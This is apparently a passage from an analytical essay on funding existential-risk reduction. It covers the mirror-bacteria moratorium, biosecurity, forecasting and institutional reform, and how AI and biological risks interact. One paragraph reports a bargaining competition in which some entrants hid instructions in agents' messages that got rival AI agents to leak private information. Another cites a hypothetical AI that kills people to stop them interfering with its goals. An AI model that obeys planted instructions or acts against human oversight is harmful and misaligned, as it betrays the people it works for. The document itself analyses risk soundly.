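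In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) traced the warnings about mirror life to a 1992 letter in *Science*. These warnings had little effect for a long time. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019.

In 2024 a working group examined the danger of mirror bacteria in detail. That December, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page report. Several of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, the scientists concluded that nobody should do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

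Open Philanthropy helped pay for the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*. It then supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, together with the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison. The fund organises discussions among scientists.

Official bodies responded quickly. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety checked the analysis and supported its key findings, and hundreds of scientists and policymakers at meetings in California and Paris backed the call for safeguards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

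All research aimed at making mirror bacteria is believed to have stopped, according to an article in Think Global Health. But *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written in The Straits Times by organisers of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, says there is no binding worldwide ban. The American rule does not cover private money, and extending it would require legislation.

Scientists also disagree about where research on mirror life should stop. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in a cell. Others want one for manufacturing drugs. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, thinks a broad moratorium on early research is premature.

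Some people doubt that mirror bacteria would be a serious danger. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work against mirror organisms. He expects these organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for experiments that could test such claims without making anything close to a mirror bacterium.

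Agreement came more easily partly because scientists had little to give up. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror molecules, told BBC Science Focus that the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the opposite. Researchers can therefore renounce the bacteria and still work on the molecules. No company or laboratory yet depended on making mirror bacteria, which also helped.

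Suppose the whole campaign costs $20 million, and that without it mirror life has a 1% chance of appearing this century and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does. If the campaign prevents a tenth of that risk, it lowers the chance of extinction by one basis point. But if Perrin is right and the chance of mirror life causing extinction is closer to 0.1%, the cost rises to $2 billion per basis point. The size of the campaign's effect is also debatable. Nobody is known to have been working on mirror bacteria when the warning appeared, so the campaign may mainly have prevented future projects. But earlier warnings had not stopped governments from funding such projects.

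Preventing mirror life looks more promising than defending against it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States should commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are, and should keep work on countermeasures as a constrained backup plan.

### Evidence from ordinary outbreaks

Many biosecurity projects also help against common diseases, so funders can test them even though nobody can observe a prevented extinction. A detection network that misses winter influenza is unlikely to catch an engineered virus. If air cleaners reduce colds in a hundred schools, the funder learns within a year that staff switch them on and that they work in real classrooms. AI safety grants offer fewer chances to test a defence against milder versions of the same threat.

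Air cleaners that work against influenza might work less well against an engineered pathogen, which could spread differently or infect people at much lower doses. Donations for air cleaners are also more likely than donations for respirators to replace money that others would have spent, because air cleaners have everyday benefits. A school district may buy them anyway to reduce absences, but it has no similar reason to store respirators for an attack that may never come. A donor might therefore pay for the trial in schools and leave the wider purchase to governments.

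### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. A study that finds gaps in DNA screening helps suppliers close them, but attackers can also use it to find the gaps. The Microsoft researchers worked with suppliers on a fix before they published, and an independent organisation now decides who can see the sensitive details.

The need for secrecy makes biosecurity projects harder to choose and harder to evaluate. Grantmakers can't publish a full list of the attacks that worry them and invite the public to compete for grants to prevent them. Applicants may have to leave out the facts that best explain why their work matters. When a project ends, its evaluators may be free to report that a safeguard failed but not how. Because few people can check the evidence, mistakes can last longer, and outsiders have to take more on trust.

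Under the new American research policy, an independent body will review potentially dangerous proposals and publish its recommendations every year, leaving out anything that would compromise security. The policy also suggests that journals review such work more strictly than usual. A private funder could similarly hire vetted reviewers with no stake in a grant, let them read the full file, and publish only their verdict.

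The scientists who warned about mirror life published their reasoning, although anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could read it too. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, which left time to organise, and they could hardly have persuaded biologists around the world to give up a line of research without telling them why.

### What governments spend

The US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $150 million for biosecurity so far in 2026, a little over 1% of that amount. Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no attempt to measure how much the government's spending had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

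Two international funds pay specifically for pandemic preparedness. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began in 2017 and sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026. It develops vaccines against known threats such as Lassa fever and Nipah virus, and works on methods that could produce a vaccine against a new virus within 100 days. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries.

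Only part of this spending would help in the worst cases. CEPI's fast vaccine methods might work against an engineered virus, and the Pandemic Fund's laboratories might detect it. But a vaccine for Lassa fever would not stop such a virus, and neither fund exists to stockpile respirators or clean indoor air. As a rough guide to the difference, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would prevent 20% of the harm from ordinary attacks but only 1% of extinction risk, a proportional effect twenty times smaller.

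International oversight of biological weapons receives far less money than oversight of chemical weapons. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, had a support unit of three people that cost under $1 million a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that even a very large increase in the unit's staff would cost much less than improving the world's health systems. A donor could pay for some of the extra staff, but only the treaty's member states can authorise them to inspect laboratories.

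## What money buys in better institutions

The case for funding institutions is that capable officials would make better use of everything else a donor pays for, including outbreak warnings and tests of AI models. This funding supports four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | Intended effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and decision methods | Tournaments that find and train accurate forecasters | Governments prepare for the right danger before it arrives |
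| Expert staff | An office of scientists who advise legislators | Officials recognise bad technical advice and write rules that work |
| Rules that represent future people | A commissioner who reviews new laws for long-term harm | Politicians find it harder to ignore costs that fall after the next election |
| Cooperation between rival states | Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts | Wars become less likely, and states feel less pressure to neglect safety |

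Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, spent about 15 days investigating democratic and institutional reform. It saw the small number of other longtermist funders focused on the cause as a reason to support it, because the best projects are more likely to lack money. However, it doubted the long-term impact and considered the problem highly intractable.

### Forecasting tournaments

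Forecasting has the best evidence of the four, because researchers can count a forecaster's mistakes. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) attributes its success partly to training, teamwork and tracking the best performers.

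*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. They estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and revised their estimates as news came in. The volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the results may not apply to everyone.

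The project measured errors with the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens, and 1.28 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

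The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, and to average their estimates when they had several. It took less than an hour, and over four years it reduced Brier scores, a measure of forecasting error, by 6% to 11%. Teams let people share information and question each other's reasons.

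After the first year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions. If they had mostly been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his book *Superforecasting* that the project's combined forecasts beat those of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. That lead came partly from choosing good forecasters and combining their answers with better statistics, so a ministry that only trained its existing staff should expect much less.

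### From forecasts to decisions

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a ministry can spend $1 billion on respirators that would prevent $15 billion of losses if a pandemic came this decade. It should buy them if the chance of a pandemic is above about 6.7%. A forecaster who correctly raises the ministry's estimate from 5% to 10% changes the decision, but one who raises it from 10% to 15% doesn't.

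Forecasting tournaments have produced better forecasts, but there is much less evidence that officials used them. American intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market in 2010 and closed it about ten years later, without making it a routine part of their briefings. The British government started a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. There is little public evidence that either changed a decision about a catastrophic risk. A donor may therefore do more good by paying for someone inside a ministry to ask forecasters useful questions and take the answers to the minister than by paying for another tournament.

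AI could make forecasts cheap enough for officials to use every day. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models with people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 1. At the rate models were improving, the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026. If they do, accurate forecasts will no longer be scarce, and the main obstacle will be getting officials to act on them.

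In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought argued for speeding up AI applications that help people foresee dangers and reach agreements. Negotiation tools could look for deals that both sides prefer, or help check whether a state is keeping a treaty. In a 2025 competition run by MIT researchers, entrants wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained over ordinary commercial deals. Friendly agents reached more agreements. But some entrants hid instructions in their agents' messages that got opposing agents to reveal private information, so a foreign ministry has good reason not to trust such an agent with its secrets.

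Investors will pay for accurate forecasts and companies for better bargaining, so donors who fund general forecasting and bargaining tools may add little. Tools for verifying arms treaties have few private customers, so they are a better use of charitable money.

### What the 2022 Act produced

In December 2022 the United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered the government to study the dangers that existential risk donors worry about. The original bill would have created an interagency committee, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final law assigned the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

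The law, as it appears in the U.S. Code, requires a report within a year and another every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The government must also add to its emergency plans a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if critical infrastructure fails for a long time.

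The first assessment, by RAND, came out in late October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They listed how well governments coordinate as one of four factors behind changes in the risk, which supports the case for institutional work.

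They could estimate how often some natural disasters occur. A supervolcano erupts roughly every 15,000 years, and an asteroid about three kilometres wide hits the Earth about every ten million years. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and found little evidence for judging the risk of an engineered pandemic.

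Willis and colleagues based the assessment on how each disaster might unfold and where someone could intervene, rather than on probabilities, although the Act had asked for them. They had little confidence in any estimate for a new or poorly understood danger, and they thought that comparing such different risks by probability would hide more than it revealed. Their approach helps an official who has to write a plan, but a funder looking for an official probability for AI or engineered pandemics will not find one.

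The Act produced a competent study and a legal duty to plan. The study recommended more research, better risk assessments, international dialogue, and plans where the evidence is good enough. These could lead to protection, but the Act itself doesn't require any agency to buy equipment or restrict a dangerous technology.

### Rules that represent future people

A government can have excellent information and still ignore it because the benefits arrive after the next election. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, argue that politicians neglect the future for several reasons: they don't know enough about it, they care more about people now alive, and they work under rules that reward quick results. The two philosophers propose four reforms:

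- **Research institutes inside government.** These would report on long-term trends and choose their own subjects. The legislature might have to read and answer their reports.
- **Futures assemblies.** Between 50 and 250 citizens, chosen by lot and well paid, would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations.
- **Posterity impact statements.** Legislators would have to publish the expected long-term effects of a bill. In a strict version, they would pay an insurance premium to cover the harm it might do.
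- **An upper house for future generations.** Every law would need its consent. Its members, also chosen mostly by lot, would receive pensions that depended on how well things turned out decades later.

The research institutes have the strongest record. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from 1972 to 1995, produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful. John and MacAskill also cite an analysis according to which the office's work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. These are good signs that legislators' staff read the reports and that some of the reports influenced spending, but neither figure measures whether catastrophic risk fell.

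The main precedent for assemblies is Ireland, where 100 citizens began meeting in 2016. Their advice shaped the country's climate plan and led to a referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. This is evidence that citizens chosen by lot can settle a question that politicians have avoided. But the people most affected by the abortion question could speak and vote on it, and no government has tried an assembly whose main duty is to people who can't speak or vote.

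Posterity impact statements resemble the environmental assessments that many countries require. Those assessments force officials to look for harm, but they can also delay useful projects such as railways and wind farms. A posterity impact statement could delay a vaccine factory in the same way.

The pension scheme would work poorly for rare disasters. If the upper house reduced the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years from 2% to 1%, there would most likely be no catastrophe either way, so the people setting the pensions could not tell whether the members had done well or been lucky. John and MacAskill admit that the upper house is speculative and that no modern country has the culture to support it.

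Past attempts to give future generations an official representative are discouraging for strong reforms. Israel had a commissioner for future generations only from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with a veto or similar power are currently too partisan to survive a change of government, and that reformers should begin with advisory ones. But Congress also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had no veto.

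Some advisory bodies on long-term policy have lasted for years. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The first Welsh commissioner opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport. The government cancelled it in 2019, though ministers also objected to its cost. A donor who wants such a body to last should look for support from several political parties before seeking legal powers for it. Even a lasting body that influences decisions on roads and pensions may have no effect on pandemics or AI.

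### Cooperation between rivals

The eradication of smallpox is the most successful case of rival states cooperating against disease. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States contributed money and experts. By 1980 the disease was gone. Every country could see how it would benefit, and none gained an advantage by staying out. Agreement on AI is harder because a government may think winning a race would give it power over its rivals.

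Donors can pay for unofficial talks, in which well-connected people explore ideas that their governments aren't ready to discuss. Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, held such talks on AI with John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. These meetings are cheap, but they reduce risk only if the participants can influence their leaders.

Smaller countries may also help rivals reach agreement. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closes on 23 October 2026, offers about $10 million for work on what countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore can do to make AI safer. One suggestion is that they check, as neutral parties, whether others are keeping an agreement. The grants count as AI safety funding, but methods of checking an AI agreement might later be useful for other technologies.

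### When better institutions raise the risk

The Soviet Union studied smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate it. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. More capable scientists and planners made the programme more dangerous. Many institutional improvements can likewise make harmful projects more dangerous. Accurate forecasts can help a government prepare for a war it intends to start, and better coordination can help a small group take over a state.

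General improvements to institutions can also raise risk, even when everyone means well. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, studied grants that make scientific institutions more effective, for example by testing different ways of awarding research money. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward a period when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy asked how dangerous that period would have to be for faster science to do more harm than good.

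In his simplest version, a parent can delay scientific progress by one year. Without the delay, the child spends one more year in the dangerous period, with an extra chance *d* of dying. Let *U* be the value of a lifetime. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the extra year costs 2*dU*. The benefits of the year's science arrive slowly and go to the grandchild, whose life is better by a fraction *x* because of higher income and a fraction *y* because of longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

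2*dU* = (*x* + *y*)*U*, or *d* = (*x* + *y*)/2

Clancy estimates *x* at 0.125% and *y* at 0.261%, which makes the break-even value of *d* about 0.2% a year. In his preferred version of the full model, the break-even value is 0.12%, or roughly ten million extra deaths a year at today's population. He then used the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk to estimate the actual danger and got between 0.002% and 0.04%, at most a third of the 0.12% break-even value. Faster science is therefore clearly worth having if the dangers stop short of ending civilisation.

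The possibility of extinction can reverse that result. The tournament's experts gave forecasts that imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of the model, Clancy would not speed up science under the experts' figures if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it is at least 14,000 years under the superforecasters' figures.

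Geruso and Spears's 30 billion future lives come to a little under 300 years of welfare at today's population. A funder who expects that many should therefore welcome faster science if the superforecasters are right and oppose it if the experts are right. MacAskill's 500 million years would exceed both thresholds, so a funder who expects that long a future should oppose faster science under either forecast. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and his preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

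The answer also depends on what ends the dangerous period. If science produces the defences, then speeding it up brings both the danger and the defences forward by a year, and the dangerous period gets no longer. If the defences come from somewhere else, such as AI companies working separately from universities, faster university science makes the dangerous period longer. Both groups in the tournament expected the yearly risk from engineered pandemics to fall after 2050, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

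A donor can avoid much of this problem by choosing narrower improvements. For example, helping a research agency to recognise dangerous experiments gives up some of the wider benefits of helping it to approve every grant faster, but is more likely to reduce risk.

### Why the cost per basis point is so hard to estimate

Unlike the Good Judgment Project, a national futures assembly would have no control group. Institutional projects also tend to work through many people's decisions, so even a historian with all the records may be unable to tell which reform prevented a war.

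If advocates spent $2 million on getting the 2022 Act passed, the Act would have to reduce existential risk by 0.002 basis points, or one chance in five million, to match a standard of $1 billion per basis point. That seems easy to achieve, and the Act may well have achieved it, but no conceivable study could detect so small an effect.

The problem is worse because an institutional reform could increase risk. A bad estimate for a vaccine stockpile usually means paying too much for a small benefit. But suppose a $20 million reform has a 60% chance of removing one basis point of risk and a 40% chance of adding one. It removes 0.2 basis points in expectation, at $100 million per basis point. If the chance that it helps is really 50%, the expected reduction is zero, and at 45% the reform adds 0.1 basis points of risk in expectation.

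Willis and colleagues point out that low confidence in an estimate is different from a low probability, so uncertainty about the benefits of institutional grants doesn't mean the benefits are small. A funder can still compare these grants by whether officials used the work, whether it concerned a named danger, and how easily someone could misuse it.

### The quality of the futures that survive

Even a perfect estimate of existential risk could leave out much of what institutions do. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) divides the value of the future into the chance that humanity survives and how good the future is if it does. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future that follows is only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best possible.

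If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best possible one, the expected value of the future is 8% of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival to 100% would increase this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would increase it to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, which is 36 times as large. At the margin, one extra percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as one extra percentage point of survival.

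MacAskill's argument favours institutional work because governments decide who holds power and whose interests count. His suggestions include preventing a small group from using AI to seize permanent control, and agreeing on rules for the resources of space before anyone can claim them. Some of the worst outcomes, such as an inescapable dictatorship, count as existential catastrophes. But a future half as good as it could have been may not count as one, and if it doesn't, a funder who measures only basis points of existential risk would put no value on improving it.

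The arithmetic compares the sizes of two problems but not how much a dollar can do about each. Nearly everyone prefers survival to extinction, but people disagree about what an ideal society would be like, and a donor's favourite reform could make things worse. The effect also has to last, because a better constitution improves only a few decades if later generations rewrite it. MacAskill replies that advanced AI could make early decisions unusually permanent, for example by letting a government enforce its laws forever. That is plausible, but permanence would also make a bad choice more harmful.

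### Is there still time?

If powerful AI arrives soon, most institutional reforms will come too late. Astralis Foundation expects AI systems that can automate AI research within a decade, and sees a serious possibility that they will come much sooner. The next American assessment of catastrophic risk isn't due until December 2033. If a donor pays to train schoolchildren in forecasting, it may take 20 years for any of them to become ministers.

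Governments can move faster when frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 2023, Britain created its AI institute within months, and other countries copied it. In both cases, officials built something small for a particular danger without reforming the whole government.

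*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) distinguishes targeted reforms from broad ones, and urgent reforms from patient ones. The objection that powerful AI may arrive before reforms take effect is strong against broad, patient work but weak against an emergency communication line or a plan that officials could use next year. If a reform will take 15 years to work and there is a 60% chance that powerful AI will make it irrelevant before then, it still keeps 40% of its value. To deserve a grant, it would have to be two and a half times as good as it would if AI were far away.

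## How the risks affect one another

A vaccine that stops a pandemic does little lasting good if an AI system kills everyone ten years later. The value of reducing one risk therefore depends on how dangerous the others are. The stronger this dependence is, the more a funder loses by scoring AI, biosecurity and institutional grants separately instead of planning them together.

### Surviving two independent risks

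Let *a* be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, and *b* the probability that a biological event does. If the risks are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely, humanity survives both with probability

*S* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If AI risk is 10% and biological risk is 3%, which are close to Ord's estimates, the chance of survival, *S*, is 0.9 × 0.97, or 87.3%. Cutting AI risk by one percentage point adds 0.97 points to *S*, while the same cut in biological risk adds only 0.90, because there is a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe would undo the benefit. If AI risk were 50%, the same biosecurity work would add only 0.50 points.

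| Risk removed | Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87.3% | 0 |
| Biological risk only | 90% | 2.7 |
| AI risk only | 97% | 9.7 |
| Both | 100% | 12.7 |

The gains from removing each risk alone add up to 12.4 points, but removing both risks gains 12.7. The extra 0.3 comes from cases in which both catastrophes would have happened, so preventing just one would have saved nobody.

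The value of each kind of work thus depends on the other, but this doesn't mean a funder should split its money evenly. At these levels of risk, removing a percentage point of AI risk is worth slightly more than removing a point of biological risk, and when AI risk is 50%, it is worth almost twice as much. Under the formula, work on the larger risk is therefore the better use of money if a point of either risk costs the same to remove.

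The interaction is also too small to affect most grants. A very successful AI programme might reduce AI risk by 0.1 percentage points. Removing one percentage point of biological risk would then raise the chance of survival by 0.901 percentage points instead of 0.900. That difference is negligible when estimates of the risks themselves differ by factors of ten or more.

These effects grow when the total risk is high, which Ord discusses in an appendix to *The Precipice*. If humanity faces one risk of 90% and another of 10%, its chance of survival is 9%. Removing the smaller risk raises that to 10%, while removing the larger one raises it to 90%. The larger risk is nine times the size of the other, but removing it does 81 times as much good. Someone who is very pessimistic about AI therefore has a reason to concentrate on it.

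Real risks may not be independent. For example, an AI catastrophe might have a 10% chance of happening and a biological catastrophe a 3% chance. If the biological catastrophe could happen only in a future that also contained the AI catastrophe, the total risk would be 10%, and removing the biological risk alone would not reduce it. If the two could never happen in the same future, the total would be 13%, and removing the biological risk would reduce it by the full 3 points. The more causes the two risks share, the less a funder gains by removing only one of them.

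### Risks that return every century

The interaction is stronger if both risks continue for many centuries. Thorstad models this by splitting each century's risk into biological risk and all other risk, and assumes for simplicity that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century. The total risk per century, *r*, is then the sum of the two risks, and humanity can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries' worth of lives.

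If the existential risk in every century is 3% from biology and 10% from AI, the expected future lasts 6.7 centuries. Permanently cutting the biological risk to 2% adds 0.64 of a century. But if AI risk has already fallen permanently to 1%, the same biosecurity work adds 8.3 centuries, or 13 times as much. If the work lowers biological risk for only one century, it is still about three times as valuable with AI risk at 1% as at 10%.

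This effect is much larger than the one the survival formula gives for a single century. However, it depends on AI risk falling by nine percentage points, far more than any one funder can expect to achieve. A biosecurity donor needs a forecast of AI risk even if it never makes an AI grant, because the value of its grants depends on whether the world as a whole will make AI safe. The model also does not favour an even split between the two risks. Removing a percentage point of AI risk gains exactly as much as removing a point of biological risk, so the funder should pay for whichever reduction is cheaper.

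### When one reform reduces both risks

Better institutions might reduce AI and biological risk at the same time. Suppose a reform cuts each risk by 5%, so that AI risk falls from 10% to 9.5% and biological risk from 3% to 2.85%. The chance of survival rises by about 0.62 percentage points. A programme that worked only on AI could achieve the same gain by cutting AI risk by 6.4% instead of 5%, so the reform's effect on biological risk is worth only as much as that slightly larger cut.

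Breadth is worth even less if we use the estimates of the tournament superforecasters, who thought AI was a much more likely cause of extinction than the other risk. A programme that worked only on AI would then need to cut AI risk by just 5.1% to match a reform that cut both risks by 5%. Breadth helps most when the risks are about equal. If each were 5%, a specialist programme would have to cut one of them by 10% to match the same reform.

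An institutional project can still be the best grant available if it is cheap or unusually effective, but a funder shouldn't rate it much higher just because it applies to several dangers. The calculation also treats the reform as equally effective against both risks, but a health ministry that learns to act on outbreak warnings may not get any better at regulating AI companies.

### Why cost-benefit tests can fail

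Large spending on preventing catastrophes creates another kind of dependence between them. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society can make the wrong choices by applying a cost-benefit test to each catastrophe separately, even if the catastrophes occur independently. Paying a great deal to prevent one leaves the society poorer, so the cost of preventing the next is a greater burden.

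In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both today and at that date. Welfare in each period is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption in that period, so extra consumption helps people less as they get richer. Consumption starts at 1.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
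|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one catastrophe, even though each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, because people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe. Once they have given that up for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs.

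Martin and Pindyck sum up their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to prevent a catastrophe, and *τ* the share that preventing it would actually cost. The number *η*, like *θ* in Growiec and Prettner's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *η* is above 1, the benefit *B* and the cost *K*, both measured in welfare, are

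*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …) / [(1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂)…]

with the sum and the product covering only the catastrophes it prevents. In one of their examples, the first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two smaller ones each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing the first alone scores 1.33, and preventing all three scores 1.37. The best choice, at 1.41, is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the largest. A planner who began with the best single project and then added to it would never find that pair.

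They also applied the method to rough figures for seven dangers, including a "mega-virus", bioterrorism and climate catastrophe. The results depended on *η*. When *η* was 2, society should prevent five of the seven, including the mega-virus and bioterrorism but not climate catastrophe. When *η* was 4, it should prevent the mega-virus and climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, even though preventing bioterrorism was still worth more than it cost.

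The result matters much less for a foundation than for governments that might spend several per cent of national income on safety. After society has prevented one catastrophe, a second project is worthwhile only if *B*₂/*K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁. In one example *B*₁ is 5.25, so the second project must be worth more than 6.25 times its cost. But *B* is proportional to the share of the risk that a project removes. Most grants remove far less than 1% of a catastrophe's probability, and even if the first project removed 1%, the second would have to be worth only 1.05 times its cost.

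Extinction doesn't fit the model well either, because Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes reduce consumption, can happen repeatedly and always leave survivors. This is why other dangers have opposite effects in their model and in the survival formula. In their two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33% of consumption to prevent the first catastrophe if it were the only danger, but 40% when the second is also present, because poorer survivors value what they have left more highly. Extinction leaves no survivors, so this effect doesn't apply. AI risk can therefore weaken the case for preventing a pandemic that kills everyone, while the risk of economic disasters strengthens the case for preventing one that leaves survivors poor.

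### Prevention, response and resilience

A funder also has to decide at what stage to stop a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, with probability

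*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the probability that it then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

For an engineered virus, screening DNA orders reduces *c*, respirators reduce *g*, and remote shelters with their own food reduce *e*. If these probabilities are 20%, 30% and 5%, the risk of extinction is 0.3%, or 30 basis points, and halving any of the three cuts it to 15. A funder should therefore look for the probability it can halve most cheaply. Comparing cuts in percentage points would mislead it, because a five-point cut removes 7.5 basis points of risk if it lowers *c* to 15%, but all 30 if it lowers *e* to zero.

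When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is usually hard. A very large asteroid impact, for example, does global damage almost at once, so response can do little. Money for deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies would achieve more. For most risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on prevention, response and resilience if the budget is large enough, because the cheapest improvements to each one eventually run out. But they consider only extinction. Prevention also stops smaller disasters, so a funder who cares about those has a reason to spend more on it.

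Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between risks, but their layers of defence help identify which measures work against both AI and biological threats. A virus spreads from person to person, which gives people time to respond, and isolated communities may escape it. In their AI example, a system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. It may become dangerous in a single leap. Clean air would not stop it, and a shelter might only delay it because it can search for survivors.

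Biosecurity also reduces AI risk if a hostile AI system would use a pathogen as its weapon. Suppose such attacks account for 2 of the 10 points of AI risk. A biosecurity programme that cut the risk from all engineered pathogens by a tenth, including those released by AI, would then add 0.46 points to the chance of survival instead of 0.27. This estimate is probably too high, because a capable system could choose another weapon if people were well protected against pathogens.

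### War and other risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself, and some risk factors weaken all three layers at once. A regional war, for example, might kill relatively few people but stop governments from cooperating against a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack on one airport diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that aircraft had to taxi along the runway, where two of them collided.

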